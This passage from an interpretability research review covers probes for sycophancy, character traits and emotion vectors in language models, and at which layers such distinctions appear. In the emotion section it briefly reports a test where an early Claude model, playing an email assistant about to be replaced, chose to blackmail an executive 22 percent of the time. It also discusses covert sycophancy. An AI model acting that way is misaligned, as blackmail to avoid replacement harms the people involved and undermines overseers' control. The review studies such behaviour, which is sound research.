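Probes for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, have a similar limitation. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) predicts how strongly a model prefers the correct answer to the user's wrong suggestion, and explains up to 74 percent of the variance. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROC values above 0.90 for detecting sycophantic replies. Both predict the assistant's behaviour, and their labels don't distinguish between two reasons a model may give in to its user: it may have changed its estimate of the facts, or it may still represent the user as wrong and agree anyway.

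Behavioural evidence suggests that models sometimes confuse whether a person believes a claim with whether the claim is true. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) examines why models often fail to confirm that a user holds a belief when the belief is false. In one model, reducing attention to the claim during answering partly corrected this failure but did not improve the model's ability to judge whether the claim was true. The model may therefore be assessing the claim's truth when the user has asked about the belief.

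Reading the assistant's beliefs would also be difficult. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of what the model believes.

A direct test could reuse much of the material in existing prompts. In an example from *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), the user asserts that George Auriol worked in London, while the model's stored answer is Paris. A researcher could have the user write "I think he worked in London, but my brother thinks it was Paris", then make a second version with the cities swapped. Both cities would appear in each version, and the assistant's default belief would stay the same. A probe for the user's belief would have to give a different output for each version, while a probe for the assistant's belief would have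 to give the same output for both.

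## Current and previous speaker: trait and emotion probes

A model could track the traits and emotions of the user and the assistant in two ways. It could use one set of directions for the assistant and another for the user throughout the conversation. Or it could use one set for whoever the current text is about and another for whoever came just before, and reuse both sets as the turns alternate. Two studies from April 2026 suggest the second arrangement. The first probes for the traits of characters in a list and the second for the emotions of speakers, so both test how a model represents whose trait or emotion it is. The studies are not fully independent, because Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is an author of both.

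### A probe with several classifiers

In *Slot Machines*, Paul Bogdan and Lindsey mainly studied Qwen3-32B. They prepared 10,000 prompts in which a user lists eight characters for a story and describes each in four sentences. Each description implies one of 15 traits, such as brave, patient or calm. They recorded the residual stream at layer 45 of 64 on the full stop of every sentence, giving 32 vectors per prompt.

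Suppose Alice is brave and Bob, the next character, is calm. The vector at the end of one of Bob's sentences should encode Bob's trait, and a probe can test whether it also encodes Alice's. Bob's sentences come from a common pool of descriptions and don't depend on Alice's trait, so a probe can't predict her trait from their wording. If the probe does predict it, attention must have carried the information over from Alice's tokens.

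An ordinary linear probe has a single direction for each trait. It would miss information if the model stores "brave" along one direction while Alice is the topic and along another once Bob is. The multi-slot probe therefore has K linear classifiers, called slots, each with its own directions for all 15 traits, and it learns which ones to use where. For a vector h and a character e, it works in three steps:

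- Each slot k computes a raw score for every trait, z(k) = W(k)ᵀh.
- A routing layer for character e computes a weight for each slot from the same vector, α(e) = softmax(R(e)ᵀh).
- The probe adds up the slots' scores in proportion to these weights and turns the totals into probabilities, p(e) = softmax(α(e,1) z(1) + … + α(e,K) z(K)).

All characters share the same slots, but each place in the list has its own routing layer. Training adjusts the slots and routing layers together to raise the probability of the correct traits, and the labels don't specify what any slot is for.

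This example uses invented numbers for two slots and two traits. At the end of Bob's sentence, the first slot's scores are 0 for brave and 3 for calm, and the second slot's are 3 for brave and 0 for calm. If Bob's routing layer gives the slots weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the combined scores are 0.3 for brave and 2.7 for calm, so calm gets a probability of 0.92. If Alice's routing layer gives them weights of 0.1 and 0.9, brave gets a probability of 0.92 for her, so the same vector gives the right trait for each character.

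Each vector gives one example per character introduced so far, for a total of 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 144 examples per prompt. Bogdan and Lindsey trained on 80 percent of the prompts and tested on the rest.

The probe as a whole isn't linear because its routing weights depend on h, so some of its success could come from computation in the probe itself. To test this, the researchers trained a separate, ordinary linear classifier for every combination of sentence and character. Overall accuracy was 50.3 percent, compared with 56.3 percent for a multi-slot probe with four slots and 6.7 percent for guessing. The pattern of successes and failures was broadly the same as the multi-slot probe's.

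### The current character and the one before

The table shows how accuracy rises with the number of slots.

| Model | 1 slot | 2 slots | 3 slots | 4 slots | 5 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.7% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.7% | 44.1% | 49.7% | 50.3% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.8% |

The first two columns are close to what we would expect if each slot handled one character. Of the 144 predictions per prompt, 32 are about the character whose description the model is reading. A probe that got those 32 right and guessed the rest would score about 27 percent. A probe that also got the predictions about the previous character right would score about 46 percent.

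The routing weights in Qwen3-32B are consistent with this interpretation. One slot specialises in the current character, whatever its position in the list, and another in the character immediately before. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the current-entity and prior-entity slots. Accuracy drops for characters further back, except for the first one in the list, whose trait can still be read late in the passage.

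The weights of the two slots are almost unrelated, with a correlation of .11. The probe could hardly work if the model stored both characters' traits along the same directions, because the vector at Bob's full stop would then contain "brave" and "calm" with nothing to show which character had which trait.

The slots also differ in how they arrange the traits. The similarities between the weights for each pair of traits in one slot have a correlation of only .34 with those in the other slot. If the prior-entity slot were a rotated copy of the current-entity slot, the correlation would be 1.

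A prior-entity slot could also explain Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's results on prompts such as "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". A probe at the last token could classify the user's trait correctly by reading the previous person's trait, whether or not that person is the user.

### When the user and the assistant take turns

To test whether roles matter, Bogdan and Lindsey set up a game in which the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, and they gave the probe five slots. The current-entity and prior-entity slots appeared again, and neither was tied to the user or the assistant. On each turn, the current-entity slot held the trait of the speaker's character.

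Another slot depended on the role only in relative terms, holding traits of characters that the current speaker, whether user or assistant, had described in earlier turns. Because the turns alternate strictly, these characters were always described an even number of turns ago, so position alone might explain this slot. But no such slot emerged when the user described all eight characters, which suggests that the role contributes something. The researchers call the additional slots fragile. The slots vary between model families, and their clean structure breaks down when one turn describes several characters.

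Traits that the user had introduced stayed consistently somewhat more readable in later turns than those the assistant had introduced. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that this is because chat training teaches the model to make its replies depend on the user's messages more than the user's messages depend on its replies. Both kinds of trait use the same slots, so they differ in strength rather than in where the model stores them.

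In the last version of the game, the assistant described itself in its first turn and the user did the same in the next. The descriptions came from the same pool, rewritten in the first person, so the assistant might say that it wakes at dawn without an alarm. Source, subject and holder were now the same, so an effect of any of the three could have shown up. Accuracy and routing hardly changed. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B-A22B showed no special treatment of self-descriptions either.

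The experiment covers only a narrow kind of self-knowledge. Claude wrote the assistant's self-description, and the game explicitly invites hypothetical characters, so a model could treat this "me" as another one. It can't show whether a model has a special representation for what it learned about the assistant in training, such as its name or developer.

### Which copy the model uses

Alice's trait can be read from both her own tokens and Bob's. To find out which copy the model uses, Bogdan and Lindsey switched to short lists of the form "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." and ran 200 trials for each of four questions. For three of the questions, they copied activations from a list with different names or traits. For the fourth, about opposite traits, they steered the model instead.

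| Question | Changing Alice's own tokens | Changing the copy on Bob's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Shifts the answer | Shifts the answer |
| Do any neighbours have opposite traits? | "Yes" rises whichever way they steer | "Yes" rises or falls as predicted |
| Is anyone tall? | Shifts the answer | Almost no effect |
| What is the tall character's name? | Shifts the answer | No effect |

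The model uses the copy on Bob's tokens to relate two neighbours to each other, but it uses a character's own tokens to answer a question about that character alone.

The third question, whether anyone is tall, gives better evidence for this than the fourth, which asks who is tall. A "tall" on Bob's tokens should be enough for a "yes" to the third question, but it has almost no effect. On the fourth, Alice's own tokens still carry her original trait, and the model may use that instead of a conflicting copy.

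Many models also struggle to separate two facts attached to the same word. Given "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks.", Qwen3-32B performed barely above chance at completing a sentence about who prepares or consumes what. Much larger models, such as Qwen3-235B-A22B, also made regular errors. Most models were almost perfect when four separate sentences stated the same facts. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded on the original sentences too, and Bogdan and Lindsey don't know how they do it.

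They suggest that probing the assistant's tokens for the user's opinion might expose covert sycophancy, where an assistant claims to reason independently but follows the user's opinion. A high probe score would not be enough to show this, because in their own experiments a probe can decode Alice's trait from Bob's tokens even when the model does not use it there.

### Vectors for 171 emotions

The second study examines the emotions of speakers rather than the traits of characters in a list. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words, a total of 205,200 stories. They told it not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so a "nervous" story might have a player pacing outside the coach's office with sweaty palms.

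The researchers then ran the model on the stories and averaged its activations, starting from the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. If m(e) is the average for emotion e, its vector is

v(e) = m(e) − average of m over all 171 emotions.

To reduce the influence of anything unrelated to emotion, they also ran the model on emotionless dialogues, found the main directions of variation in its activations, and removed these from every vector. The method needs no trained classifier, because a token's score for "afraid" is how strongly its activation points along the "afraid" vector.

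The vectors respond to what a text means and not only to emotional words. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. Changing the dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams raises the score for "terrified" in later layers, even on the user's tokens, though the user isn't terrified. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the score as reflecting the model's assessment of the situation. On this reading, a vector can be active on a user's message without representing the user's feelings.

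*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeats the procedure on Gemma-2-27B before any chat training, using new stories written by Claude. In both Gemma and Claude, the main axis of variation among the vectors runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. It accounts for 26.7 percent of the variance in Gemma and 26 percent in Claude, and its correlation with human ratings of pleasantness is 0.72 in Gemma and 0.81 in Claude. The base model has no trained assistant persona, so this arrangement doesn't depend on one. Much of it is already present in Gemma's token embeddings, before the first layer, so the stories' vocabulary accounts for a good part of it. Hollowell did not test whether the model separates one speaker's emotions from another's.

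### Why the vectors do not follow one speaker

At the end of the user's turn, the emotion vectors seem to switch from representing the user's emotion to representing the one the assistant is about to express. Sofroniew and colleagues tested eight prompts in which the user's feelings should differ from the tone of the reply, such as a message from someone planning to drive all night without sleep to save on a hotel. The vectors' scores at the end of the user's message barely correlated with their scores at the token just before the reply (r = 0.11). The scores at that later token also better predicted the emotions in the first 20 tokens of the reply (r = 0.87, against 0.59 for the scores from the user's message).

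The emotion vectors can also switch within a turn from representing one character's emotions to another's. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, gives the example of Claude writing a story, where the vectors represent the character's emotions for a while and may return to representing Claude's at the end.

In a test for blackmail, the "desperate" vector becomes active for both the assistant and another character in the same transcript. Claude plays an email assistant at a company and learns that the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair. The vector becomes active when the executive begs a colleague to keep the affair quiet, and again when the assistant works out how few minutes it has left. An early version of the model chose blackmail 22 percent of the time. Steering along "desperate"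 raised this rate and steering along "calm" lowered it, so the "desperate" vector affects what the assistant does even though it applies to any character.

The model can also retrieve a person's emotion when that person is mentioned again. In 16 short texts, two people have different emotions, and a later sentence refers to both. At each reference, that person's emotion became active again in later layers, while the other person's stayed low. So the model tracks who feels what without keeping each person's emotion active at every token.

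Sofroniew and colleagues also searched for a probe that would reveal a speaker's emotion at all times, even when the emotion has nothing to do with the conversation. They generated texts that open by stating a character's emotion, then trained one logistic regression on the activations from that character's words to identify which of 15 emotions the text had stated. Chance accuracy is 6.7 percent.

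| What the character does after the opening | Accuracy on held-out texts |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion | 71.3% |
| Hides it behind another emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story with a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

Attention could have produced these high scores by carrying traces of the opening statement to the later tokens, without any lasting emotional state. The probe's scores were very low on a large collection of ordinary documents, and the highest-scoring passages had little recognisable emotional content. The researchers suspect that the probe had overfitted to its training texts. The low scores are better evidence for this than the lack of emotional content, which is weak evidence by itself because a probe for unexpressed emotions should sometimes respond to passages that express none.

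The researchers also computed vectors from dialogues in which a character conceals one emotion behind another. Steering along the vector for concealed sadness made a bereaved character answer that he was fine. The vectors seem to represent that someone isn't voicing an emotion the situation calls for, rather than the hidden emotion itself, so the researchers call this emotion deflection. Steering along these vectors had little or no effect on blackmail, which counts against reading them as the assistant's own suppressed anger or fear.

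### Present-speaker and other-speaker vectors

To see whether the model also represents the emotion of the party who isn't speaking, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with a randomly chosen emotion for each, such as an excited human and a melancholy assistant. They put the dialogues into the usual chat format and computed four vectors for each emotion instead of one, covering each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn the activations came from.

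| Whose emotion | On the user's turns | On the assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| The user's | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| The assistant's | Other speaker | Present speaker |

Vectors with the same name are similar. The vector for the user's anger on the user's turns closely resembles the one for the assistant's anger on the assistant's turns, and the two other-speaker vectors are similarly close. Present-speaker and other-speaker vectors are nearly orthogonal, even when they come from the same tokens. If the model had fixed directions for each party, the two vectors in each row would be similar instead.

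The researchers found no significant representation specific to the user or to the assistant. They then replaced the user and assistant labels with generic names for two people and recomputed the vectors, both with the bare dialogues and with the dialogues framed as a story the assistant tells. The resulting vectors were all highly similar to the originals, so the model seems to use the same pair of representations for any two speakers.

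The vectors from the original stories are closer to the present-speaker vectors than to the other-speaker ones. On short prompts that imply an emotion without naming it, scores from the story vectors and the present-speaker vectors agreed with an average R² of 0.66. On about 6,300 transcripts of the model's own conversations, the average correlation was 0.65. Agreement was much lower for "calm" and "loving". Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that people express these emotions differently in dialogue and in stories.

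The two April studies disagree in one respect. Bogdan and Lindsey found that the current-entity and prior-entity slots arrange the traits differently, while in the other study the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors arrange the 171 emotions in much the same way. The difference in methods may explain this, because a trained classifier's weights depend on which other features it has to ignore, whereas a difference of averages doesn't. Emotions also share a strong axis from unpleasant to pleasant, which would make any two arrangements of them look alike, while the 15 traits were chosen to be distinct in meaning.

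### The other speaker's emotion or the reply to it

Both kinds of vector could depend on the tone of the current turn. A speaker's emotion shows in their own words, so a present-speaker vector might represent that a passage is angry without attributing the anger to anyone. When the user is angry, the assistant may apologise or try to calm them down. An average over replies to angry users will include those reactions even if the model does not represent the user's anger at that point.

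The other-speaker vectors contain the present speaker's reactions to the other speaker's emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the present-speaker vectors closest to each other-speaker vector. For another speaker's anger, the closest were "sorry" (cosine similarity 0.355), "guilty" (0.338) and "docile" (0.332). For another speaker's fear, the closest was "valiant" (0.268), but the list also includes "paranoid" (0.251) and "afraid" (0.205), so the vector may partly represent fear spreading from one speaker to the other.

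Steering gave similar results. After the greeting "Hi, Claude.", adding the vector for another speaker's anger made the model apologize, and adding the one for another speaker's fear made it offer reassurance. The vector for another speaker's surprise worked less well, making the model welcome its user to a luxury car dealership.

Across all 171 emotions, intense feelings in one speaker tended to go with low-intensity feelings in the other (r = −0.47), but there was no such relationship for pleasantness (r = 0.07). The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to regulate the emotional intensity of a conversation, but they note that the pattern could also come from the artificial dialogues. They assigned the emotions at random to avoid this, but the model that wrote the dialogues may have written better ones for more plausible pairs of emotions.

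Even with random pairing, a reply can reflect the message it answers. A stricter test would keep the words of the assistant's turn fixed and change only the user's emotion in the turn before. *Slot Machines* has this advantage because Bob's description is independent of Alice's trait, so it gives stronger evidence that a model carries forward information about the previous party. But nearly all of its traits belong to invented characters, which makes the emotion study better evidence about traits or emotions attributed to the user and the assistant.

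### Marking one's own messages without a separate store

These results don't conflict with the self-index, the mark that Li and colleagues found on messages under the assistant's label in some models. The emotion vectors could not have revealed such a mark, because the method subtracts it. Suppose that activations on the two parties' turns have this form:

- assistant's turn: h ≈ c + u + p(assistant's emotion) + o(user's emotion)
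- user's turn: h ≈ c + p(user's emotion) + o(assistant's emotion)

Here c is the content, u is the mark, p is the present-speaker vector for an emotion and o is the other-speaker vector. Suppose we average h over the assistant's angry turns and subtract the average over all of its turns. The mark cancels because it is the same in both averages, and the user's emotions cancel because they are random. The result is p(angry), apart from a constant shift shared by all emotions. The same calculation on the user's turns also gives p(angry), so a model can mark every token of its own messages and still use one vector for its own anger and the user's.

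Together, the two would be enough to work out who is angry. The present-speaker vector for anger would indicate that the assistant is angry where the mark is present and that the user is angry where it is absent. This resembles Zhang and McCoy's proposal that models bind contents to slots, except that the slots here are "current" and "previous" speaker instead of "assistant" and "user".

It is unknown whether any model combines them in this way. Li and colleagues tested only open-weight models, which excludes Claude Sonnet 4.5, and neither April study edited a mark of source. One could remove the mark from an angry reply in a model that has the self-index, then ask the model which party was angry. If it then attributed the anger to the user, that would mean the mark assigns the emotion to its holder.

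Sofroniew and colleagues also can't rule out that their method missed representations specific to the assistant, but they give a reason to expect shared ones. A language model first learns to predict text by many different people, without a first-person perspective of its own, and only later takes on the role of the assistant. By then, it can already represent two speakers' emotions separately, and it can treat the assistant as one of those speakers.

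## At which layers the distinctions appear

Bogdan and Lindsey read characters' traits at layer 45 of 64 in Qwen3-32B, and Sofroniew and colleagues read emotions about two-thirds of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. Results from a single depth can't show where a model works out whose trait or emotion it is. Other researchers have trained probes or edited activations at many layers, but they mean different things when they say that a distinction "emerges" at one of them:

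- The onset is the first layer at which a probe beats guessing.
- The peak is the layer at which a probe is most accurate on prompts like those it was trained on.
- The transfer layer is the first at which a probe also works on prompts built differently.
- The layers of use are those at which editing the activations changes the model's behaviour.

The layers where activations correlate most with a distinction can be far from the layers where steering works, even within one study. Ackerman and Panickssery used their authorship vector to study the source of a text in Llama3-8b-Instruct, which has 32 layers. The activations on a text's own tokens correlate with the vector most strongly at layers 4 to 6. Steering has little useful effect in the early layers, then suddenly works at layer 14, works best at layer 16 and quickly weakens after that. The early correlation probably reflects style, since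 the base model shows it too. The chat model turns that information into a claim of authorship in the layers around 16.

### A role label can reach every token in one layer

The onset is nearly meaningless when the chat template labels the speaker. In the first layer, attention adds to token i the sum

a(i,1) V x(1) + a(i,2) V x(2) + … + a(i,i) V x(i),

where x(j) is the vector of token j, a(i,j) is the share of attention that token i pays to it, and V is the matrix that attention applies to whatever it copies. Suppose a token in the message pays 2 percent of its attention to the role word in the header. If the word changes from "user" to "assistant" and the attention shares stay the same, the sum changes by 0.02 × V × (x(assistant) − x(user)). This shift is small, but it has the same direction for every text, so a linear probe trained on enough tokens can find it.

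Li and colleagues found that in Qwen3.8-27B, the assistant's version of a message can be distinguished from the other versions after a single layer. This shows that the activations carry the role label, which is almost unavoidable, but not that the model has inferred anything about itself.

Li and colleagues guard against this by requiring the self-index to appear beyond the first third of the network. This rule changes the result for five of the 12 models that they class as having no index. In these five, the assistant's version stands apart in some early layers, including 13 of 64 in Qwen3.5-27B, but in none of the later ones. None of the five recognises its own messages. Their later layers may still contain the label, because the measure is a ratio of distances and the index also disappears if the user and system versions move apart.

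The onset is more informative when no label reveals the answer, as with a user's age, but it depends on the number of test conversations. With 400 conversations and two equally common classes, a probe has to score about 54 percent to beat guessing at the usual 5 percent significance level. With 4,000 conversations, about 51 percent is enough. A bigger test can therefore move the onset to an earlier layer in the same model.

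The onset also depends on the baseline. Metzgar's probes for a human or AI partner beat chance at all 41 depths of LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, but beat the code-word control only from depth 5 on, which is the better estimate of the onset.

### A peak can be a plateau

Metzgar's most accurate probe is at depth 39, close to the end of the network. Its accuracy of 79.5 percent is not far above the average over all depths, which is 73.6 percent even with the weak early probes included. If the first five depths average about 57 percent, the other 36 average about 76 percent, which is within 4 points of the peak. The standard error of a score near 80 percent on 400 conversations is 2 points, so the peak could easily have been at a different depth in another sample of conversations.

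Metzgar also picked the best layer by its score on the test conversations, which favours a layer that did well on them by chance. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues avoid this in *STONIC* (2026), a study of the values that language models express. They split their 5,144 situations into one set for training the probes, one for choosing the layer and one for the final score.

Chetvergov and colleagues also read the activations at several token positions, including the end of the prompt and the tokens of the model's decision. The probes test holder, since the decisions belong to the model. Unsurprisingly, the activations encode the decision more clearly once the model has written it down than at the end of the prompt. The researchers treat only the end of the prompt as evidence about what precedes the choice. The layer at which a probe's accuracy peaks therefore means little unless the token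 position is also given.

A distinction can be present at one position in the text and absent at another. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Li and colleagues found the self-index at all 80 layers where the reply begins, but at no layer on the message itself.

### Truth probes that are accurate and backwards

A probe's accuracy can also peak at a layer where the model does not yet represent the property in question. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to tell true statements about cities from false ones, then tested each probe on other kinds of statement at the same layer. The city statements have no named speaker or believer, so the experiment does not test source, subject or holder.

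The probes used the activations at each statement's final full stop. Those trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on new statements of that form from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means they separated true from false almost perfectly but with the labels reversed. They worked on negated statements only from the middle layers onward.

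The four kinds of statement suggest why:

| Statement | True? | Does the city belong to the country? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | No |

Truth and the match between city and country always agree in the first two rows, so training can't separate them. They always disagree in the last two, so a probe that detects the match gets every negated statement wrong.

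Let g be the shift in the activations that comes from truth and m the shift that comes from the match. A true ordinary statement then lies at g + m and a false one at −g − m, so a probe built from the difference of averages points along g + m. For negated statements, the true ones lie at g − m and the false ones at −g + m. The probe ranks them correctly only if (g + m)·(g − m) is positive, and this product equals

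‖g‖² − ‖m‖².

The probe is therefore backwards while m is longer than g, useless when they are equally long, and right once g is longer.

Poulis and colleagues measured how much truth-related variation each of these two directions explains. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explains about 0.38 and the general truth direction about 0.1. At layer 12 each explains about 0.33, and by layer 16 the general direction explains more. They describe the early probes as capturing sentence polarity, meaning whether a statement contains "not". But polarity alone would not give an AUROC near 0, since every statement in the negated set contains "not". The early signal has to combine polarity with truth, as the match between city and country does.

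Studying one layer can therefore lead to a wrong general conclusion. Bürger and colleagues (2024) analysed only layer 12, where these two directions happen to be equally strong in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and argued that truth occupies two dimensions, one for each direction. Poulis and colleagues interpret this two-dimensional structure as a temporary stage in the model's processing.

A probe for self and other could fail in the same way. A probe trained on "I am tired" and "She is tired" may reach perfect accuracy within a layer or two because it detects the pronoun. The equivalent of negation here would be a quotation, such as a user's message in which a neighbour says "I am tired". Testing the probe on such quotations at every layer would show whether it ever tracks who "I" refers to.

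Ye and colleagues come closest to such a test for source, because they applied their role probes to mislabelled conversations at every layer. In all four models, the scores stay close to those for correctly labelled text throughout. The truth probes recover in the middle layers, but the label does not seem to affect the role probes' scores more than the style does at any layer.

Ye and colleagues infer that the label's influence vanishes as the model processes the text. But they use only probes that can read the label accurately from neutral text, so the label must still be present at any layer with such a probe, even if style has more weight.

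### The layer results side by side

In the table, "single layer" means that the study's main results come from one layer, so they do not show at which layers the distinction appears. Layer counts exclude the token embeddings unless stated otherwise.

| Study | Tests | Model and layers | Token position | Result | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, distances | Source | Qwen3.8-27B, 64 | Message text and start of reply | Own message stands apart at every layer | Onset |
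| Li and colleagues, edits | Source | Qwen3.8-27B, 64; gpt-oss-20b, 24; gpt-oss-120b, 36 | Message, its closing tokens and the question | Effect mainly before the last third | Use |
| Ye and colleagues | Source | gpt-oss-20b, 24, and three others | Every token of the text | Style outweighs the label throughout; main figures from the middle layer | Transfer |
| Ackerman and Panickssery | Source | Llama3-8b-Instruct, 32 | Token before the answer | Steering works from layer 14, best at 16 | Use |
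| Neplenbroek and colleagues | Holder: the user | Gemma 3 12B, 48; Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | Last token | Slightly better than guessing in some later layers | Onset |
| Metzgar | Holder: the user, as human or AI | LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, 41 depths with embeddings | Token before the reply | Above chance throughout, above the control from 5, best at 39 | Onset and peak |
| Zhu and colleagues | Holder: a character | Mistral-7B-Instruct, 32 | Last token, one attention head at a time | Best head for the character's belief at layer 10 | Peak |
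| Prakash and colleagues | Holder: a character | Llama-3-70B-Instruct, 80 | Last token | Order of the drink at 34 to 52, the drink itself after 56 | Use |
| Bogdan and Lindsey | Holder: characters | Qwen3-32B, 64 | Full stop of each sentence | Layer 45 | Single layer |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Holder: speakers and characters | Claude Sonnet 4.5, number not public | Averages over many tokens | About two-thirds of the way through | Single layer |

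Subject is missing because most experiments on it also used a fixed layer. Ferrara compared layers, but no single depth stood out in the results.

### Edits stop working while the information is still there

The best-supported pattern in the table is that editing the self-index affects the model's answer mostly before the last third of the network. Li and colleagues edited the index in windows of eight layers and measured the effect on the answer to "Who wrote the message?" Most of the effect came from the tokens that close the message, not from its text. Yet every model that recognises its own messages carries the index at every layer of the last third. A probe trained there could read the distinction even though changing it hardly affects the answer.

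The network's structure guarantees part of this. The answer depends on the message's tokens only through attention, so editing those tokens' activations after the final layer can't affect it. Edits in the layers just before that have few chances to matter. The informative part of Li and colleagues' result is how early the effect fades.

Edits to early layers may look weaker than they should because the role header is unchanged and later layers can copy the label from it again. The label stays removed only if the edit continues through those layers.

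Ackerman and Panickssery found that removing the authorship vector beyond layer 16 had no effect, even though its correlation with the model's answer rises steeply between layers 14 and 16 and then stays high. The previous explanation doesn't apply here, because they edited the token just before the answer, where a change at any layer can affect the output. They suspect that the later layers have already begun to convert the decision into the letter of the chosen option. The letters for "me" and "someone else" were balanced across the prompts, so the authorship vector can't represent which letter to write.

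In Prakash and colleagues' experiment on beliefs, editing the activations at the last token changes which drink the model looks up if the edit is made in earlier layers, and replaces the drink it has already found if the edit is made in later layers. A probe for the character's belief could therefore succeed at both depths while reading different information at each.

Metzgar's steering results don't help show at which layers the distinctions appear. The steering changed the 15 layers with the most accurate probes all at once, so any of them could have produced the effect, and it didn't test the layers with less accurate probes.

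The edits suggest that these models use information about authorship or belief in the middle layers, and that it remains readable in later ones. The evidence comes from a few models answering explicit questions. In the number game, where the model isn't asked who wrote what, Li and colleagues edited all layers together, so their results don't show which layers matter, and these could be different.

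### Why half the depth is not the same place in every model

The layers reported for these distinctions are hard to compare, even as percentages of model depth, because they were identified in different ways and at three different token positions. Steering for authorship works best at 50 percent of the depth of Llama3-8b-Instruct. Bogdan and Lindsey chose to read traits at 70 percent in Qwen3-32B. Metzgar's probe peaks at about 98 percent in LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, but the location of that peak is uncertain. These figures therefore don't show that models work out authorship first, then traits and finally the kind of partner they have.

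A layer's position doesn't determine what it does, even among models with the same architecture. Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B share a 64-layer design, but when measured the same way at half depth, only Qwen3.8-27B has the self-index.

Depth also varies with the task within a model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues could read the truth of simple statements about cities in the early layers, but the correctness of sums only much later. "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France" behaves like a simple statement when the list has two cities, because the model only has to check that both are French. With five cities it has to count, and the probes succeed later and less well. Inferring a speaker's beliefs may likewise be harder than recognizing the speaker's name, so a later peak in probe accuracy can mean that the prompts were harder.

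Li and colleagues edited windows of eight layers, which is an eighth of Qwen3.8-27B but a third of gpt-oss-20b, so they could locate the effect much less precisely in the smaller model. About the most precise description that fits both models is that the effect appears before the last third of the layers.

To find out whether models separate source, subject and holder at different depths, researchers would have to probe for all three in one model, at the same token and with prompts of similar difficulty. They would also need a control and a transfer test at each layer. None of the studies in the table does this.

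## How well the probes carry over to new prompts and scenarios

A transfer test applies a trained probe, without retraining it, to prompts that differ from its training prompts in a known way. If the probe fails, it was relying on something the change removed. If it succeeds, the test has ruled out one shortcut, but the probe may still fail under a different change.

### From new wording to new models

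Suppose a researcher trains a probe on chats in which someone is angry about a late parcel, and the probe has to classify that person as the user or another agent. The table lists ways to change the test prompts, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| What is new | Example | Shortcut that the test rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "My parcel is a week late" becomes "A week, and still no parcel" | Memorised phrases |
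| Topic | The anger is about a cancelled train | Vocabulary of one topic |
| Format | The story is an email instead of a chat | Length, layout and position |
| Scenario | Two agents quarrel over a document while the user watches | A fixed plot, in which the same party always complains |
| Speaker or persona | The assistant plays a pirate | Habits of one character |
| Model | A different model reads the prompts | Peculiarities of one network |

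The order is only a guide. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes its wording, yet it made the early-layer truth probes of Poulis and colleagues rank false statements above true ones.

Transfer to a new model is usually a weaker claim than transfer to new prompts or scenarios, because researchers can't reuse the same probe. A weight vector fitted to Qwen's activations is meaningless in Gemma, whose residual stream has different axes and often a different number of dimensions. Researchers therefore train a new probe in the same way and check whether the result repeats. If the new model is a fine-tuned copy of the original, they can try the old weights.

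### Splitting by scenario

A random split can make an easy test look like a hard one. Take an invented data set of 12 prompts, with three wordings of each of four scenarios:

| Scenario | Who is angry | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Late parcel | The user | 1, 2, 3 |
| Broken lift | The user | 4, 5, 6 |
| Noisy party | Another agent | 7, 8, 9 |
| Lost keys | Another agent | 10, 11, 12 |

A random split might set aside prompts 2, 6, 7 and 11 for testing, which leaves two other versions of each in the training data. A probe that has learned only that parcels and lifts go with the user, and parties and keys with someone else, gets all four right without any information about anger. Most random splits have this problem. If four of the 12 prompts go into the test set at random, a given test prompt has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 9/165) of having at least one other version in the training data.

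Splitting by scenario puts all versions of a scenario in either the training set or the test set. If the researcher trains on the parcel and party scenarios and tests on the lift and keys scenarios, a probe that learned only the vocabulary of the training scenarios will perform at chance.

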